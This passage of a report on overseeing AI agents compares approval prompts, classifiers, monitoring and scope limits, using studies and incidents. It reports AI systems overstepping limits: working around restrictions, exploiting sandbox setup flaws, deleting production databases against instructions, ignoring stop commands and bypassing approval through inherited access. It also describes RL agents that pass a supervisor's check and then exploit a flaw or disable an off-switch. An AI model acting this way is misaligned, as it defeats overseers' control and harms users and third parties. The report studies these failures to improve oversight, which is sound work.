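None of this evidence supports removing limits. The tester study compares two restrictions, approval prompts and a classifier. The classifier works more like a scope limit than an approval gate because it normally restricts the agent without asking anyone. An agent with no check would have run all 1,053 dangerous commands, so even the inattentive testers did better than having no check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

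### What experienced users do instead

Experienced Claude Code users are less likely to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

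Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. But a user who can refuse an action at a prompt has less need to interrupt, so some of the added interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Manual was the default at the time, so new users approved each action unless they changed the setting.

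The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In Anthropic's sample of stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval for an action. These questions are rarer than permission prompts and give the user something to decide, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

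Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, even as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The product was also improving during this period, so the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the better results. Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

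### Designing agents around their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant approval works badly, but they don't conclude that agents should have more autonomy. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who must approve a rapid stream of actions starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Like Bainbridge, they warn that the user's skills fade as the agent does more of the work. Longer stretches of autonomy would make this loss of skill worse.

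The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. The paper reports no experiment that measures this effect. Anthropic's tester study supports the narrower claim that attention declines within a session, but it did not test whether people lose skills over months.

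Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence for this. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but must authorize an agent's actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that tired users may not read them and that an explanation can increase users' trust in a wrong answer.

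Their remedies aim to save the overseer's attention for decisions that need it and to keep her skills in use. A developer could have the agent finish a logical unit of work before requesting review, or have the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. An employer could rotate reviewers, require breaks and have people regularly do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

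They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. Planted errors might also improve detection by making bad commands less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also produced more false alarms, so a programmer trained this way might refuse more harmless commands.

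## AI agents that share work with people or meet a limit

Researchers have given language models the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement. These studies measure how an agent's own work changes when a person supplies information in pieces, does part of the task or blocks a step, whereas tests of approval prompts measure how well people check an agent's actions.

### An instruction split over several turns

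In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. One original instruction was a math problem that asks when a boy will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long until he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting.

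Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions, which covered programming, database queries, math and three other kinds of task. They ran each instruction ten times in each format. In one format, they split the instruction into pieces, and another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average this way than when they got the whole instruction at once. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the drop came from spreading the information over several turns.

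They also tried two remedies on four of the tasks. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, restating everything at the end | 76.6 |

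In the last row, the model ends up with the same information as in the second row but scores 14 points lower. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those wrong answers. A programmer whose corrections aren't working may therefore get better results by opening a new session and giving all her requirements at once.

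Splitting the instruction also made the results less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues measured the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over the ten runs. The gap more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. The models could still do most of the tasks, but less dependably, which made their performance harder to predict than if they could not do certain tasks at all.

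However, the measure is coarse. On a pass-or-fail task, the gap is 100 points whenever at least two of the ten runs succeed and at least two fail. A model therefore looks as unreliable on a task it solves eight times in ten as on one it solves half the time.

A model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the full instruction at the start. When the instruction arrived in pieces, a gap of about 30 points remained even with the temperature at 0 for both the model and the simulated user, probably because small differences in an early reply led to different conversations.

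In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to produce the effect. The main experiment may understate the problem, because models that received the instruction in pieces could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

These results support premise 1's concern about adding steps between person and machine, but they apply to steps where the person gives new information, not to steps where the person only gives consent. A programmer who gives Claude Code a complete request and then approves 20 commands adds no new requirements, so her session is closer to the single-instruction format. It would be closer to the split format if she kept changing the request.

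A user who doesn't yet know everything she wants also can't put it all in a single instruction. If she gives an agent only the first piece and lets it work alone, it has to guess the rest. This experiment did not test the fair comparison for her, which is between a conversation and a long autonomous run based on an incomplete request.

### Sharing control with a user

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which both the agent and the user have to act. For example, when a customer's phone has no mobile data, the agent can turn on roaming in the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 played the customer and operated a simulated phone, and each agent attempted 114 such tasks four times.

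GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, solved 42%. When the agents controlled the phone as well as the account, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher, respectively. Both models also did better than in the ordinary shared task when they had the right sequence of actions but still had to guide the customer through some of them. Working out the solution and guiding the customer therefore each caused some of the failures.

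The agent working alone had an advantage because it received a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as success, whereas the agent in the shared task had to find out what was wrong by talking to the customer. The simulated customer also made mistakes, which made the task impossible to complete in 3 of the 50 conversations that Barres and colleagues checked. At that rate, such mistakes could explain about 6 points of the difference.

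Agents working alone outperformed those sharing control by 30 to 40 points on tasks with few actions, but by less than 20 on tasks with many. The smaller gap doesn't show that sharing control becomes harmless on long tasks. Agents that shared control solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions, so their success rate had little room to fall further.

Barres and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that an agent would succeed on all of several attempts at a task. An agent that solves each task half the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding on all of four attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about as often on single attempts at the phone tasks as on a set of airline tasks, in which the customer only supplies information. Over repeated attempts, its success fell faster on the phone tasks. The phone tasks may differ from the airline tasks in other ways, so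 shared control isn't the only possible cause.

Success also depended on the customer. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator who had average technical skills than with an anxious retiree who found step-by-step instructions confusing. The type of customer plays the same role in the variance formula as the mode, so an observer who knows the customer type can make a better forecast.

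These two studies tested models released by the spring of 2025, and newer models may handle shared work much better. Rabanser and colleagues provide indirect evidence from models released up to mid-2026. Over two years, reliability improved moderately on an earlier version of the customer service benchmark, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer but controls all the tools. Reliability barely improved on GAIA, where the agent researches questions by itself, so progress has not been slowest on tasks that involve talking to a user. But they did not compare the same task with and without a user, so their results can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

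### How consistent agents are when they work alone

Agents behave inconsistently even when nobody interrupts them, which weakens the claim that a more autonomous agent is easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 where the model allowed it, and found low consistency in all 15 models. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt.

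The consistency score slightly overstates how consistent agents are. An agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average with only five runs per task, because some tasks will have four or five matching results by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that, from one run to the next, an agent tended to choose similar kinds of actions but take them in a different order. Costs varied too, especially on GAIA. They scored this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the cost by its mean and raising e to the negative of the result. Three runs with equal costs score 1, and three that cost $1, $2 and $3 score about 0.66. Most models' costs became less predictable as the tasks got harder.

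Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior can vary more.

To measure what they call predictability, they had agents rate their confidence in each result from 0 to 1. If c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports a confidence of 0.8 every time. Its confidence matches its success rate, and it scores 0.84, but its reports don't help a user tell which tasks failed. An agent that reports a confidence of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure scores a perfect 1.

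Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Their ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA. This ability matters for approval gates because an agent that could identify which of its results were likely to be wrong could request a review of only those, so its user would see fewer prompts.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers require more reliability from agents with more autonomy. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its failures, but unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. This argument for human review depends on the reviewer catching the failures, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to catch dangerous commands. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that comparisons between agents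 can change with the choice of tasks, the running time allowed and the judge. A company therefore needs to measure consistency on its own work before it decides how long an agent can run alone.

### Longer runs and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' errors become less consistent as they reason and act for longer. They divided error into two parts:

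Error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent has to estimate how many files a change will affect, and the right answer is 10. If it answers 14 every time, its average squared error is 16, all of it from bias. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time, its average squared error is also 16, but all of it comes from variance. A user who has seen the agent answer 14 several times can correct for the bias, but she can't correct an error that changes direction from run to run.

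Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To rule that out, the researchers divided the runs on each question or programming task into a longer half and a shorter half. Both halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half. Since the total error was similar, the longer runs varied more and were therefore less predictable.

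Variance's share of error can rise while an agent becomes more predictable. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, variance's share rises from a third to two-thirds, even though variance itself has halved. The paper also reports that variance made up a constant or growing share of error on the hardest questions as Qwen3 models got larger. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so this does not necessarily mean they became less predictable.

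The runs also varied in length on their own. A run that goes wrong may take longer because the model is trying to recover, so the errors may cause the length rather than result from it. When Hägele and colleagues let models reason for longer, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So a user can't assume that stopping an agent earlier would make its results more consistent.

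They suggest that random errors accumulate during a run unless something corrects them. In a simple invented model, each of 100 steps adds an independent error with a variance of 1, so the final variance is 100. Suppose a person removes the accumulated error every ten steps, most recently at step 90, but introduces a new error with variance r each time. The final variance is then 10 + r. The checks make the result more predictable if r is less than 90 and less predictable if r is greater, which illustrates premise 3. A careful reviewer might keep r close to zero, while someone who gives new requirements at every check could make it large.

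Errors can also be corrected without a person. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't do this in the real world because it can't undo most actions. But a coding agent could make several attempts in separate copies of a project and keep the one that passes the most tests. Limiting each attempt to its own copy would make a long run more predictable without handoffs.

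### How a learning agent can respond to interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more numerical reward. Human intervention can change which actions earn the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes in therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay inside, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

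They make the same point with a two-state decision problem. In state 1, the agent can get a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or get a reward of 1 and move to state 2, where it can get 1 at every step. Each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. An overseer sometimes interrupts the agent in state 2, and the agent gets no reward for an interrupted step.

| Agent's plan | Value without interruptions | Value if the overseer interrupts half the time in state 2 |
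|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Move to state 2 | 2 | At most 1.75 |

The 1.75 consists of 1 for the first step, 0.25 for a 50% chance of earning 1 on the second, and at most 0.5 for everything after that. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1. An overseer who sees it stay there might wrongly conclude that it would never go to state 2.

Whether the agent learns this depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if the overseer prevents the agent from taking it. It values the move to state 2 at 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 2, so the agent continues to prefer that move. Sarsa uses the next action that actually occurs, even if the overseer imposes it, so its estimate for the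 move falls to 1.75 or less and the agent learns to stay in state 1.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property, and that Sarsa gains it if the algorithm replaces the overseer's action with one the agent would have chosen. The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the overseer can't interrupt it every time from the start.

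This kind of agent won't learn to avoid its overseer, but it also can't plan for her interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people shut a robot down every night at 2 a.m., it should prepare for this, which may require a completely different solution. Similarly, a coding agent needs to anticipate a programmer's meeting if it is to ask its questions before she leaves. A user may therefore want an agent to plan for some interruptions and ignore others.

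### Agents that adapt to oversight

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this work to any situation in which something changes the agent's chosen action, such as a safety rule, a human override or a damaged motor. In the main experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. It could earn 1 point more by exploiting a flaw in the rewards than by doing the task properly. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stopped it, with a penalty of 3 points.

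Researchers trained agents 100 times with each of four algorithms and got the same result every time. The last column comes from a separate experiment with an off-switch.

| Algorithm | Where the agent chose to work | What it would do in the simulation | What it tried to do in reality | Did it learn to disable an off-switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit the flaw | Exploit the flaw | No |
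| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit the flaw | Exploit the flaw | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit the flaw | Exploit the flaw | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Do the task properly | Exploit the flaw | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa, like Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, learns from the actions the agent would have chosen. It ignored the supervisor, as Q-learning did, and the supervisor kept stopping both. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually occur, and it avoided the supervisor by working in the simulation. Evolution strategies try out many complete ways of behaving and keep those with the highest total reward. They produced an agent that passed the supervisor's check and then, in reality, exploited the flaw.

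How an algorithm responds to the supervisor depends on whether the quantity it maximizes includes the effect of the intervention. Earlier researchers had suspected that the response depended on whether the algorithm learns from its own current behavior ("on-policy") or can learn from some other behavior ("off-policy"), but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignored the supervisor.

Ignoring interventions has a drawback. In another experiment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The two algorithms that left the off-switch alone learned to drink the whisky because they ignored this randomness too.

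The agent trained with evolution strategies is the hardest to predict for a supervisor who can see only the simulation, because it behaves well there but badly in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious. An agent that often runs into a limit can therefore give its developers useful information.

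These experiments used very simple agents, so they don't directly show how a language model will respond to a permission prompt. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), developers increasingly train language-model agents by rewarding the final outcome. This method resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning, because the outcome includes the effect of any limit the agent met along the way. Training could encourage agents to work around a limit if doing so leads to a reward.

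However, the agent has to try an action before a reward can reinforce it. In the paper's experiments, models had to decide whether to switch to a different action after a failure. When switching was rare in the data the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it even rarer, including where it would have helped. The same may be true of stopping to ask, since an agent that never stops at a limit during training can't be rewarded for doing so.

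### When agents work around a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their agents had mishandled limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. OpenAI reported that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had meant to allow.

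One interpretation is that the limit caused the erratic act. An agent normally takes the usual route if it can, so blocking that route forces it to do something else. Suppose that without a limit, 95% of runs take one route and 5% take another. The chance that two runs do the same thing is about 90%. If a limit then blocks both routes, and half the runs stop, 20% ask for help, and 10% try each of three workarounds, that chance falls to 32%. The limit has made the agent much less predictable.

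But this happens only because the agent doesn't respond to a limit consistently. If 95% of the blocked runs stopped and reported the problem, and the other 5% asked for help, the chance that two runs match would be about 90% again. Developers can make a restricted agent more predictable by training it to stop, without removing the restriction.

The other interpretation is that the limit revealed a disposition the agent already had. An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles and one that respects them look the same until they meet a restriction. More freedom would hide the difference, much as the agent trained with evolution strategies hid its behavior from the supervisor. The user would see fewer surprises in ordinary work but would be less able to predict what the agent will do at the next limit.

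These interpretations can both be true, because the limit can trigger an act that also depends on the agent's disposition. Removing the limit might help if it is the main cause, but it only postpones the problem if the disposition is the main cause.

Some limits are also set by people other than the agent's developer. Several of Anthropic's cases involved websites run by US government agencies, and a developer can't remove a restriction on someone else's website by giving the agent more autonomy. An agent that works for longer without human involvement may meet more of these limits while nobody is watching.

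Anthropic responded by further restricting its agents, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This limit keeps an agent from reaching a real website during those tests, whatever it is inclined to do, but only if the limit works as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside that it was not supposed to. However, models had exploited mistakes people made in setting up the sandboxes, though none of this compromised outside systems.

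An agent that reads its instructions too broadly is different, because it may not have recognized that a limit applied. This resembles mode confusion, except that the agent, rather than the person, is wrong about what the current settings allow. Stating the agent's authority more clearly could help. When Yang and colleagues added missing rules to users' requests, permission classifiers approved far fewer unauthorized actions. The same information might help the agent itself, but it would do little to stop an agent that understands a restriction and works around it anyway.

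A list of incidents can't show how often agents met a limit and stopped, so it can't establish how common it is for agents to try to get around one. Developers could test for this by giving an agent the same task many times in a closed environment under three conditions: no obstacle, an ordinary fault such as a broken link, and an explicit restriction. Looking for another route is reasonable when a link is broken. If the agent also looks for another route when it meets an explicit restriction, it isn't distinguishing restrictions from faults, and giving it more freedom won't teach it to do so.

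## Oversight designs for AI agents compared

An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles can do more harm when it has more freedom, which is a reason to give agents very little freedom. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a broad case for keeping people in control. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the paper warning that oversight degrades the overseer, so they also know the weaknesses of human control.

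### The case for tight limits

The argument has five premises.

1. Autonomy comes in degrees, and each increase moves some control from people to the system. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then how to use its tools, and then which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.
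2. Language models make mistakes and behave inconsistently at every level.
3. Greater autonomy amplifies these faults. An error in one step carries over into the next, and actions that look safe separately can combine to do harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent can also do more damage if the agent has access to more accounts.
4. Below the highest level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous operations in advance. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that nobody foresaw and may override human control.
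5. Semi-autonomous agents can provide the benefits of automation while people keep some control, and full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They consider the objection that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

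"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" bases its premises on a review of product descriptions, surveys, case studies and earlier research, and judges how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It does not measure how often agents fail at each level of autonomy. The paper predicts that an agent will become less consistent as people program and guide less of its behavior, which contradicts the claim that restricting autonomy makes an agent less predictable. Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer runs vary more supports this prediction. But Laban and colleagues found that models also became less consistent when a user gave an instruction in pieces.

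The fourth premise depends on what counts as full autonomy. In their list of levels, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code even when a programmer approves every command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a secure sandbox doesn't meet that definition, however long it works alone. Under the second definition, the argument strongly supports scope limits but has little bearing on approval gates. Two of their recommendations, clear boundaries for agents and reliable ways to override them, are consistent with that definition.

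Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is good evidence for putting a person between a computer and an irreversible act. However, the people involved had independent information to check and a single momentous decision to make, which is usually not true of a programmer answering her fiftieth permission prompt.

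In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications. But they warn that people trust automated systems too much and that some decisions come too fast for a person to review. Sandboxing limits the harm an agent can do, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. It doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to act directly in the world, such as answering customers by email.

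Because each safeguard has gaps, Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers may need to combine several. Combining them helps less if they miss the same things. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, about 100 would have passed both the human tester and the classifier if their mistakes had been unrelated. The actual number was 110, so the two checks tended slightly to miss the same commands.

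### How failures change with autonomy

The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected allow a partial check on the premise that risk grows with autonomy. The researchers classified 453 as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work, and the user delegated it, approved proposals or observed. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups. The table shows the five that concern control most directly. An incident can involve more than one kind.

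| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Nobody had a real chance to step in before the action took effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
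| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Attempts to intervene or hand over failed in 42 incidents, 25 of which involved systems with low autonomy, so a user who takes part in every exchange can still be unable to regain control. In one example, the companion chatbot Replika continued or intensified its sexual advances after users rejected them.

Wang and colleagues found that higher autonomy changed how far harm reached and whether anyone could undo it. When a chatbot invents a newspaper article, a reader can check the claim before acting on it, and the company can correct the output. But an agent may already have changed something by the time its user learns of the mistake. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore her place. She had no connection with the agent or its user. Google's Antigravity agent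 deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's stored files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Low autonomy more often gives a person the chance to decide whether to act on the system's output, but the harm can still be severe. The low-autonomy incidents include suicides by people who had become attached to chatbots.

The incident counts can't show which autonomy level fails more often, because nobody knows how much people used systems at each level. There were 1.9 times as many low-autonomy incidents as high-autonomy ones. If journalists were equally likely to report failures of both, and people used low-autonomy systems 1.9 times as much, the failure rates would be equal. If people used low-autonomy systems ten times as much, high-autonomy systems would have the higher failure rate.

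The record also leaves out most failures that organizations caught internally, and it may overrepresent severe ones. Wang and colleagues checked 280 incidents that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in the two databases. All 23 fit the 12 kinds of failure already identified.

The two groups also differ in other ways. Many of the low-autonomy systems are chatbots and voice assistants, while the high-autonomy incidents come mostly from recent years. An agent that carries out a plan after its user approves it counts as high autonomy, so the study doesn't compare the same agent with and without approval gates. Wang and colleagues recommend tests that keep the model and task the same and change only the oversight arrangement.

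### Five ways to oversee a database migration

Oversight designs range from approving every action to approving none. An invented example shows how five designs differ. An online shop wants an agent to move 2 million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent needs 60 actions to write a copying script, back up the old database, copy the records, compare the results, switch the website to the new database and delete the old one. Its only mistake is that the script leaves out 60,000 customers who never gave a phone number.

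| Design | Approval gates and handoffs | What the programmer must know | Time she has | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 60 gates | What each command will do to the data | Usually unlimited, but short if the agent stops partway through the switch | The agent waits |
| Approval of a plan | 1 gate, and another for each change of plan | Whether the steps are complete, safe and in the right order | Unlimited, since work has not begun | Nothing happens |
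| Approval of high-stakes actions | 2 gates, before the switch and the deletion | Whether the new database is complete and whether she can go back | As long as the old database can stay in use | The old database remains |
| Monitoring with a stop control | None planned, and a handoff if she stops the agent | What the agent is doing and whether it can stop safely | Hours for a slow copying error, seconds for a deletion | The agent continues |
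| Firm scope limits | No gates, and 1 handoff when the copy is ready | What the agent built and how to make the switch herself | Unlimited, though the copy gets out of date | The shop keeps using the old database |

No experiment has tested all five designs on the same task, so the evidence for each comes from different settings.

### Approving actions, plans or high-stakes steps

Requiring approval for each action makes the finishing time hardest to predict. Suppose the programmer answers 90% of approval prompts after one minute and the other 10%, at random, after 30 minutes. The average wait per prompt is 3.9 minutes, with a standard deviation of 8.7 minutes. Over 60 prompts, the total wait averages almost four hours, with a standard deviation of 67 minutes. Over two prompts, the total wait averages about 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes.

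The 60 prompts also don't help her much with the missing customers. In one of them, the agent asks for permission to run the copying script, but the prompt doesn't show which records the script leaves out. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands even when the text of the prompt made the danger clear. The design works better when the task is short and a large share of the actions are doubtful, as in Yan's experiment.

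If she approves a plan instead, she can give it her full attention before anything has changed. She might notice that the agent intends to delete the old database on the day of the switch and tell it to wait a month. She would not discover the missing customers, because the plan says to copy everyone and the mistake is in the script. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but nobody knows how many dangerous plans they would catch, because Anthropic did not test this.

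A plan also restricts the agent only if something enforces it. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted his production database. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is another instruction the agent weighs against others. Software that compares each action with the approved plan would be a firmer restriction, and could request new approval when the agent needs to depart from the plan.

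Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions saves the programmer's attention for the switch and the deletion. An approval gate is worth having if p × c × L exceeds the cost of asking, where p is the probability that the action is harmful, c is the chance that she catches the harm, and L is the loss the harm would cause. Suppose p is 1% and c is 50%. A gate before a deletion that could cost $100,000 saves $500 on average, while a gate before a command that could waste $20 of computing time saves 10 cents. The second gate may also tire her, which would lower c for the first.

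At the gate before the switch, she can see that the old database has 2,000,000 customers and the new one has 1,940,000, but only if the request includes those numbers. A request that just asks whether to proceed would give her no reason to refuse.

It is hard to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A spending threshold would flag the ticket, but it might not have flagged the dozen eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought for about $31 when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. A classifier can judge less obvious cases, but Ji and colleagues found that Claude Code's classifier missed many unsafe actions when the request was unclear about the permitted scope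 or the risk.

An agent can also get past an approval gate by using someone else's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated part of a system, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Letting the agent run

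With monitoring and a stop control, the agent acts without waiting for approval. The programmer has a good chance of catching the copying error if the copying takes six hours and a display compares the number of customers in each database, but almost no chance of catching a sudden deletion. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups on the same service, in about nine seconds. Someone who glances at a log every ten minutes has a 1.5% chance of looking during any particular nine seconds, and would still have to understand the problem and respond.

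An automated monitor can catch a harmful action in time if it checks the action before the agent takes it. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged an internal agent's attempt to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs before the commands took effect. A human monitor is more useful for problems that develop slowly or require knowledge of what the user wanted. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than less experienced ones.

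The stop control also has to work without the agent's cooperation. The agent that kept deleting Gmail messages despite stop commands had irreversibly removed more than 200 by the time its user reached her computer and ended the process. A control that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have been safer than a message asking it to stop.

Under firm scope limits, the agent gets a copy of the old database, an empty new one and no password for the live website. It can write, test and repair its script without asking anyone. If the programmer overlooks the missing customers at the final handoff and makes the switch, 60,000 people can't log in, but the old database still has their records, so a loss that could have been permanent can be repaired. The programmer also knows that the agent can't affect the live site while it works, which makes the worst outcome easier to predict.

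That prediction is only as reliable as her knowledge of the limits. The PocketOS agent used an access token that someone had created for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete production data. A person who believes in a limit that doesn't exist is much like a pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode. She should therefore test the agent's credentials before the migration begins by trying a forbidden operation on a disposable database.

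Anthropic describes sandboxing, one way to limit an agent's scope, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability must be configured. Scope limits must cover reading and sending data as well as deleting it. Someone got a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records by making a request that looked like routine administration. A copy of the shop's database contains the same private information as the original, so the agent should have no network access while it works on the copy.

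For this migration, combining oversight designs is better than using any one alone. The agent can build and test the new database under firm scope limits, and the programmer can approve the switch and, a month later, the deletion of the old database. She then has only two decisions to make, and a comparison of the databases can inform both. A task that requires constant contact with the outside world, such as negotiating with suppliers, would need more monitoring because its limits could not be as tight.

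### What every design needs

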